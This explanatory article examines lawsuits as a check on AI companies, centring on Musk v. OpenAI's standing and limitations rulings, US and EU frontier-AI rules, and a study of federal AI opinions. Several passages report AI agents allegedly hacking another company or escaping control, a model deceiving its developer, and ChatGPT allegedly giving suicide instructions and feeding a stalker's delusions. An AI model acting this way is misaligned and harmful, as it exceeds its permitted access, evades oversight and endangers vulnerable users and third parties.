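# Lawsuits and leaders' public disputes as checks on powerful AI companies

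## What it means to hold an AI company to account in court

Lawsuits have become one of the main ways for people outside the large AI companies to challenge them. In the United States, founders, families of users, authors, rival firms, nonprofits and state governments have sued AI developers. The companies also sue, sometimes over laws that would bind them, and their leaders publicly criticise one another's conduct.

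People disagree about how much lawsuits and leaders' public disputes achieve. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and it can end in a binding order. Few other American institutions can currently do that to an AI developer. But a court deals only with the dispute a plaintiff brings, often years after the harm, and lawsuits and feuds may draw attention and money away from better tools, or even replace them. The question matters most for companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time.

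### Explanation, judgment and consequences

Writers often use "accountability" for almost any good behaviour by the powerful, which makes it hard to tell whether a lawsuit has produced it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The article is about European public bodies, but it includes courts among its forums, and the definition applies to companies without much strain. An AI company is accountable when it has to explain its conduct, someone judges that conduct against a standard, and the company bears consequences if it falls short.

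This definition excludes much of what companies like to call accountability. Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition, because publishing information does not guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinize it. A developer that posts a safety report on its website but takes no questions about it has been transparent but has not been held to account. Scholars have argued over whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is ever imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

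The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or a ruined career, and they can come from someone other than the forum. A public accusation from a rival chief executive may well hurt a company in this way. But the company can ignore the accusation, and nobody in the exchange has the authority to judge its answer.

Courts are strongest at the judgment part of accountability. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges apply detailed standards from statutes and earlier decisions. This advantage is smaller where few such standards exist. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose frontier models.

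### A civil case from complaint to appeal

A civil case starts when a plaintiff, who claims to have been wronged, files a complaint and delivers a copy to the defendant. According to the federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for a remedy. It also needs a cause of action, a legal ground for suing such as negligence. Everything in the complaint is an allegation at this stage. Plaintiffs commonly name the company itself as defendant, so the court does not have to work out who inside a large organisation contributed what, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

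A private plaintiff sues over its own injury and typically wants compensation or an end to the conduct. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, sues on behalf of the public and can also ask for civil penalties. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over AI agents that had hacked another company. The state asked for court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

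The choice between state and federal court depends mostly on the law involved. Federal courts hear only certain civil cases: those under the Constitution or federal law, those between residents of different states with more than $75,000 at stake, and those in which the US government is a party. Authors who sue over copyright go to federal court because copyright claims fall under federal law. Negligence and most consumer protection claims come from state law, but a family suing a company from another state may be able to use either system. A state that enforces its own statutes usually files in its own courts, as California did.

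Some cases end soon after they begin because the plaintiff withdraws or the two sides settle. The law firm Stoel Rives notes in *How Does a Lawsuit Work?* that the sides can settle at any time. Some disputes go to arbitration, a private alternative to trial.

A company that wants to fight a lawsuit often starts with a motion to dismiss. In federal court it generally has 21 days to answer the complaint, and it can file this motion before answering. It usually argues that the case should stop even if the plaintiff has the facts right. The court may lack jurisdiction, or the law may not recognise the claim. The plaintiff may have missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for filing. The plaintiff may also lack standing, the right to bring this particular case, which usually requires an injury of one's own. If the judge agrees and the plaintiff cannot repair the complaint, the case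 ends before the company has explained its conduct, and possibly without the court addressing whether the company behaved well.

A case that survives moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness before trial while a court reporter records every word. This is the nearest a lawsuit comes to the explanation Bovens has in mind, because an executive can avoid a journalist's questions more easily than a deposition. But the explanation goes first to the other side's lawyers. U.S. Courts warns in its guide for journalists that reporters have no right to attend depositions and that evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record. The public may learn what that evidence contains only if someone files it in open court or uses it at trial.

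After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides some or all of the case without a trial. The judge may grant it only if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side. Many cases end at this stage, before any witness has testified in public.

Some plaintiffs cannot wait that long and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order before trial that makes the defendant do or stop something. It requires notice to the defendant and can last until after the trial. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice, for at most 14 days. Plaintiffs often seek a preliminary injunction early, before discovery has produced much. The ruling can decide the dispute in practice, even though it does not formally end the case. If a judge refuses to block a corporate deal or the release of a model, the company may complete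 it before any trial starts. If the judge grants the injunction, the company may prefer to give in.

Lawsuits usually end in a settlement. U.S. Courts says that the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, and judges encourage the parties to settle to avoid expense and delay. Settlements can limit accountability. The company may pay a great deal, but no court rules on what it did, and the evidence, the terms and sometimes even the settlement's existence can stay out of the public record.

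If a case goes to trial, a jury or a single judge hears it. The plaintiff's witnesses testify first. After they finish, the defendant can ask the judge to end the case because the plaintiff has failed to prove an essential element. If the case continues, the jury or judge decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not, a far lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

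A plaintiff who wins may receive a declaration of the parties' rights, an injunction or money. Compensatory damages make up for a loss, and punitive damages punish the defendant and warn others. A plaintiff whom the company wronged but barely harmed may get a nominal $1. An AI company that can afford the damages may go on as before, whereas an injunction changes what it is allowed to do, provided the judge can write the order clearly and somebody checks that the company obeys.

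The losing side can appeal. The appeals court reviews the trial record for legal error rather than holding a second trial, and it can uphold the result, reverse it or send the case back for more proceedings. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that in many cases "several years or even decades" pass between filing a claim for injury and final judgment.

### Courts act afterwards, regulators can act first

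Suppose a company tests its new model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. Van der Merwe and colleagues use this case to show how negligence law could reach a frontier developer. A court would act only after the damage, once a victim had traced the worm to the company, and would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. A regulator could have required secure containment before the test, inspected it, and fined the company for a breach even if no worm got out. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective and as only one part of control, which also includes rules and orders given in advance. But the prospect of a hostile judgment may also lead a company to change its conduct beforehand.

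Lawsuits usually come after harm has occurred, which has some advantages. The duty to take reasonable care covers nearly every risky activity by default, so legislatures don't have to foresee each specific harm. Judges can look closely at the facts of one case when the technology is changing too fast for written rules to keep up. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think that courts across many states may be harder for an industry to capture than a single agency.

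Their list of weaknesses is longer. A victim may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone whose. Harm to elections or to public information is hard to frame as an injury that one person can sue over. New legal doctrine develops only when suitable cases arise, and most of those settle before a judge rules. Judges and juries may also lack the expertise to say what reasonable care means in a frontier laboratory. Fear of liability could discourage a company from investigating its own risks, because the documents might help a future plaintiff. The three would probably choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to, though they would rather have both. Courts generally treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a good rule makes a later lawsuit easier to win.

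*Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), an essay in a Columbia law journal, complicates the contrast by arguing that judges who decide AI cases are already regulating, because their rulings settle which harms count and who can seek redress. Those rulings may bring useful information to light, but they may also stretch the facts of one dispute into a rule for quite different situations. The essay adds that a narrow range of litigants and courts can skew the result. Regulators can choose which problems to take up, while judges get only those that somebody had the money and motive to bring.

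### Binding rules for frontier models in late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the EU can also shut a company out of its market.

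On August 29 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for false, incomplete or misleading answers, and if answers are insufficient, the office can do its own evaluation of the model. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

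None of this required an injured plaintiff to come forward. It is less certain that the EU AI Office has enough staff. The office added 38 people in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

The US Congress has passed no comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would make frontier developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no such bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the start of December, one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was still rewriting it, partly to reduce how far it would preempt, or override, state law. In *November 2026 US Tech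 Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that the states may move faster than Congress.

Three states have already legislated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires those large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

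*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends this design as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. But the design also lets each company largely write the standard by which the state will judge it. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that breaks into another firm's servers without injuring anyone may therefore not qualify, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

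New York and Illinois have followed California's model with laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law also requires outside audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Both states cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York had originally set those caps at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, equal to 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

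None of the three statutes gives an injured member of the public an express right to sue. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private suits. California's SB 53 reserves its penalties to the attorney general, but lets certain employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting dangers. It also leaves people's other legal remedies intact. Anyone else harmed by a frontier model therefore has to rely on older, more general law. Even California, in its case against OpenAI, brought its two claims under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

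## Who may sue and by when, as Musk v. OpenAI shows

In 2024 Elon Musk used one of these older laws, the law of charities, to sue OpenAI for turning into a business. Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and had given it tens of millions of dollars. Before a court can judge such a claim, it has to decide whether the plaintiff has standing (the right to bring the claim) and whether he sued in time. The judge let Musk sue over OpenAI's charitable purpose, which donors usually cannot do. But in May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

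### Musk's gifts and OpenAI's change of structure

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Under its certificates of incorporation, OpenAI existed for charitable or educational purposes, not for anyone's private gain, and would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes these commitments in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

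That order put Musk's gifts at more than $44 million. The judge's fuller account in January 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (on FindLaw), lowered the figure to about $38 million. Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and 2020.

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. In September he told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent, which came to almost $10 million more.

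In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that would cap investors' returns. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit still formally controls the company. However, the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* puts Microsoft's share at 27% and that of other investors and employees at 47%, which leaves the nonprofit with about a quarter.

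### Why donors usually cannot enforce a charity's purpose

A person who gives money to a charity normally loses any say over it. The money belongs to the charity and is supposed to benefit the public, so nobody has a personal claim on it like the one a child has on a family trust. Instead, the attorney general sues on the public's behalf. This arrangement also keeps charities from having to spend donations fighting lawsuits from every unhappy donor or citizen.

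Under the traditional rule in the Second Restatement of Trusts, a 1959 summary of the law that judges often follow, an attorney general, a co-trustee or someone with a "special interest" could enforce a charitable trust. The rule expressly excluded the settlor, the person who created the trust. In *Holt*, a 1964 case, the California Supreme Court let trustees sue as well, partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue a University of California foundation that had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery but not filled the post properly. In 2012 the Third Restatement added the settlor to those who may sue.

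Judge Gonzalez Rogers followed this trend. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion for summary judgment that Musk lacked standing, that there was no charitable trust to enforce, and that California's courts had never adopted the newer rule on settlors. She answered that those courts regularly consult the Third Restatement, and that Musk had a special interest anyway because he had kept a right to advise on the gifts and there was some evidence that he had attached conditions to them.

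The 2005 case helps Musk less than this suggests. The donor in that case had set out what the money was for and where it would go if the university failed to meet the terms. Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails. The lack of written terms mattered because a gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose, not for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source. OpenAI said he had given without conditions. The judge left that dispute for trial.

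OpenAI also pointed out that much of the money had passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can recommend which charities receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore also given up his right to sue. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the funds had passed the money on as he advised. She wrote that ruling otherwise would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

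A plaintiff can have standing for one claim in a lawsuit and lack it for another. Musk also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial stake. California allows such suits by the attorney general, by the charity's current members, directors and officers, and by anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk was none of these. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who joined the suit, had asked California's attorney general for authorisation but had received no reply by March 2025, so the judge dismissed the claim. She also ruled that Musk could not sue personally over his allegation that OpenAI had discouraged investors from funding its competitors, because any injury would have fallen on his AI company, xAI.

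The ruling on donors could matter well beyond OpenAI, because many wealthy people give to research nonprofits with some purpose in mind. But it is one federal judge's reading of California law, and the state's courts could reject it.

### The failed attempt to stop the restructuring

Musk first sued for breach of contract in early 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The case that went to trial began with a new complaint, which he filed in federal court on August 5, 2024. On November 14 he amended it to add Microsoft and others as defendants. The amended complaint contained 26 claims. He also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from moving further towards a for-profit structure.

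To get an injunction before trial, a plaintiff normally has to show that he will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. The injunction must also be fair to both sides and serve the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers agreed with Musk that, if there was a trust, protecting it would benefit the public and using tax-subsidised donations to build a for-profit company would do irreparable harm. But she called it a "toss-up" whether the emails had created a trust, which was not enough to show that he would probably win. In March 2025 she refused the injunction and offered a quick trial that autumn.

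The trial did not start until April 2026. By then OpenAI had finished its 2025 restructuring, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. So Musk had to ask the court to reverse the restructuring, which would have disrupted many more investors and employees than blocking it beforehand.

### The claims and remedies at trial

Few of the 26 claims reached the jury. The judge dismissed the racketeering claims and postponed the antitrust claims to a second phase. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before trial. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one should in fairness give back. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

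The nine jurors only advised the judge because these were mostly equitable claims, which American judges traditionally decide without a jury. She split the trial into two phases and would consider remedies in the second if Musk proved his case, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reports that he changed his list of remedies only weeks before the trial, and that OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" meant to recast his public story. The remedies were far more drastic than anything in the state AI laws. None of them would have required OpenAI to make its models safer, although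 a nonprofit with more money and power might have chosen to.

### Counting back from the filing dates

Statutes of limitations exist because memories fade and documents disappear, and because people eventually need to know that nobody can still sue them over an old decision. The Free Press Journal gives the limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off for each claim is the date Musk filed it minus the limit.

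| Claim | Filed | Limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the same months. Musk added Microsoft to the case three months after he sued OpenAI, so Microsoft's cut-off is three months later than OpenAI's.

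Musk made his last payment in September 2020, before all three dates. His claims could survive only under the discovery rule, which starts the limitations period when the plaintiff learns of the wrong or has reason to know of it. He needed the jury to accept both that he hadn't known and that a reasonable person in his position would not have found out before August 2021 that OpenAI was breaking the trust, or before August 2022 that it was unjustly keeping the benefit of his gifts.

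Musk had plenty of warning. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that the others were swindling him. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but that month he asked Altman to say publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

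Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him only some of the facts. A company can have a for-profit subsidiary and still be run for a charitable purpose, so he could learn of the subsidiary without learning that the purpose had gone. Altman had told him that investors in it "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their returns was above $250 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had given Musk the details of the cap or told him how much the nonprofit had handed over. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

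In January 2026 the judge refused to end the case on timing because she thought a jury could reasonably believe either side. The 2020 post was probably the hardest evidence for Musk to explain. He had publicly called the charity the captive of a large corporation, which gave him good reason to look into what happened to his money, but he didn't sue for almost four more years.

### The verdict of May 18, 2026

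After three weeks of testimony, the jurors deliberated for less than two hours. They unanimously found that Musk had filed both claims against OpenAI too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

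The verdict form required jurors to decide first, for each claim, whether Musk had sued too late. If they found that he had, they had to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had breached a trust or unjustly enriched itself, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the court filings. The jurors found that he had sued too late, so they did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Microsoft helped.

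Under the discovery rule, the clock does not run while the donor has no reason to suspect anything, so a charity that keeps its conduct secret gains no time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk called the result a licence to loot charities for anyone who can keep the looting quiet for a few years, but this gets the rule backwards. The rule is harder on a donor who watches a charity change in small, partly public steps. If he sues after the first step, he may have too little evidence of a breach, and if he waits for the last one, a jury may decide he should have sued years earlier.

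### The state of the appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A party usually cannot appeal until the district court has decided the whole case, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open after the verdict. On May 19 Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. According to the review of the filings in Mondaq, which runs to at least August 10, 2026, she had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

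International Business Times reported in the summer that Musk's lawyers were already appealing the main verdict. It seems to have confused this case with xAI's separate trade-secret suit against OpenAI. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) describes a brief filed in that suit with the same appeals court in August.

Musk's prospects on appeal look poor. The question of when he should have known about the breach is mostly factual, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by solid evidence. The judge made the same point after the verdict, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk would have a better chance if he could identify an error of law. An appeal could also reopen the question of whether donors can sue, since OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing again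 that Musk never had standing.

### What the case made public

The case produced an unusually detailed record of how OpenAI's founders treated their commitments. Early on, they agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to it. He wrote that if they were running a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk. At trial, he disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

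Evidence about Microsoft came out too. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. In 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a restructuring plan whose aims included removing the nonprofit from formal control.

Some of the record reflects badly on Musk. Altman testified that Musk had tried to gain more control over OpenAI and that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had also considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. None of this evidence was conclusive. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), the first two weeks produced no decisive evidence,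 and the trial had become a contest over whom to believe.

The public learned less about safety. In July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk information about the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the removal and described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. But Gonzalez Rogers did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI, and whether OpenAI tested its models carefully enough had little bearing on whether it had broken a promise to a donor.

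No one has clearly acted on this evidence. The court could not, because the claims were too late. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had made their agreements with OpenAI before the trial, and it is unclear whether the testimony led either of them to take another look. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over hacking by AI agents. The evidence did not obviously deter investors, and OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public after the verdict. However, the verdict depended on what Musk knew, so it does not by itself prevent an attorney general from using the same evidence.

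### A rival's sabotage or a donor's grievance

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. Both men claimed more than the jury had found, since the jurors did not have to decide why Musk sued and did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything.

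There is good evidence that Musk wanted to hurt a rival. He founded xAI in March 2023 and sued OpenAI about a year later, although OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019. His request for an injunction included measures that would have helped xAI raise money. In February 2025, while he was asking the court to keep OpenAI's assets in the charity, he led a group that offered to buy them for $97.4 billion. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

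But Musk had objected to a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, long before he had his own AI company. He received assurances that Brockman privately doubted, and he kept giving money after that. By the trial, he was asking for the damages to go to the nonprofit. The judge had ample opportunity to see his motives and still thought the claim was strong enough to go to trial.

The most likely explanation is that Musk had a real grievance but acted on it only when it became commercially useful. That would also account for the delay that lost him the case. A donor who cared mainly about the charity had reason to sue in 2019 or 2020, when less money was at stake and the changes would have been easier to reverse.

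The public should give little weight to a plaintiff's motive when judging the evidence. Brockman's notes, for example, mean the same thing whoever obtained them. A rival may also be the only person who can afford such a case. California's attorney general did not accept Musk's invitation to join the lawsuit, and few other donors could have paid for two years of litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft.

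Motive matters much more when the plaintiff chooses remedies or decides whether to settle. Removing Altman and breaking up the company would certainly have helped Musk's xAI and might have helped the charity. A private plaintiff can also trade a claim that matters to the public for something that matters only to him. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator, the retired judge R. David Proctor, to try to settle everything that remained, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported. That includes OpenAI's counterclaims, which accuse Musk of a years-long campaign of harassment. Musk could agree to drop his appeal over the charity if OpenAI drops those counterclaims. The talks are confidential, and Proctor has to tell the court only whether they took place and whether the two sides settled.

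## Which harms the law lets people sue over

Musk lost because he sued too late, but many people who believe that an AI system has hurt them must first find a cause of action that covers what happened. They have to rely on copyright, product liability, consumer protection and other law that predates chatbots. An author whose book a company copied can sue under copyright law. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's suicide have a harder case, though a federal judge let one go ahead in 2025. Someone whom a company has put at risk but not harmed usually cannot sue.

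### What federal judges have written about AI

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) examined which AI disputes reach federal judges. They searched GovInfo, the US government's public document archive, for court opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) that contained "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages. The search, last run in April 2026, found 727 opinions dating back to 2006. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559.

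The team settled on seven topics by reading small random batches of opinions together, then had the language model GPT-5 sort the rest. When they checked a random 50 opinions by hand, agreement on the topic was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Topic | Opinions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 | A litigant files a document written with AI |
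| Intellectual property | 135 | Authors sue Meta for training a model on their books |
| Consumer protection | 86 | A firm makes false claims about what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | An app stores scans of users' faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | A passenger sues Uber over an assault on a ride its software had flagged as high-risk |
| Discrimination | 22 | A job applicant says hiring software disfavours people over 40 |
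| Competition | 18 | A company accuses a maker of body cameras of buying up a competitor |

Most opinions in the largest group deal with litigants who misused AI in their own filings, so that group has little to do with holding AI companies to account. Nearly two-thirds of the other 342 opinions concern intellectual property or consumer protection. Many are disputes between businesses. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another.

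Far fewer opinions concern injury. Judges wrote 38 opinions about harmful conduct, fewer than half as many as about misleading or unfair business practices. Even those 38 cover a mix of disputes, including one in which a company accused another of using its AI service without paying. Generative AI, which produces text or images, appears in only 44 of the 342 opinions, and 25 of those date from 2025.

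The researchers then compared their topics with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. In a copy from March 2026, 261 incidents (26%) concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and another 84 concerned disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Neither group had a clear counterpart among the court opinions. Discrimination accounted for 147 incidents but only 22 opinions. Intellectual property was the subject of 135 opinions, though only two incidents were roughly comparable.

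Yu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how courts work. A negligence claim generally requires actual harm, so a near miss isn't enough. Some discrimination claims require proof that the defendant meant to discriminate, which is very hard to show when opaque software made the decision. Copyright and privacy statutes give plaintiffs clearer rules and sometimes a fixed sum per violation, so people harmed by a finished product often sue over the data that went into it.

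The database groups events by what went wrong with the technology, while the researchers grouped court opinions by legal subject. A system failure that injures someone can therefore fall under a different category in the opinions. For example, when plaintiffs blamed a railway for relying on AI to monitor its track, the researchers counted the case as harmful conduct. Also, a single coder matched the two sets of categories. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a quarter of AI harms never reach a court.

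The study has other acknowledged limits. Its two search terms miss opinions that mention only an "algorithm", and a language model did most of the sorting. The number of AI opinions has more than doubled since 2023, but part of that rise may only mean that lawyers now use the term more. Most importantly, the study covers only written federal opinions, so it leaves out cases that settled before a judge wrote anything and cases in state courts, where many of the suits over ChatGPT are.

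### The claims people bring over chatbots

By June 2026, California's courts had consolidated 12 suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion to consolidate them described eight of the suits, five of which were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The 16-year-old was Adam Raine, whose parents sued in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI sold a defective product that gave their son detailed instructions for suicide.

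Product defect claims appeal to plaintiffs because they generally don't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. But a judge first has to accept that a chatbot is a product, a category that traditionally meant physical goods. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

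That question doesn't arise in a negligence claim, because negligence covers careless conduct of any kind. A plaintiff can strengthen the claim by showing that the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent the harm. Four of the eight California suits accuse OpenAI of violating the state's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The families will have to explain how OpenAI could have acted deliberately when the alleged help or encouragement came from its software in a private conversation.

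Some plaintiffs say that a company should have warned them, and others say that it should have warned somebody about a dangerous user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a suit of the second kind, brought by an anonymous woman. She alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system shut down his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and an employee restored it the next day. She says she later reported him and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

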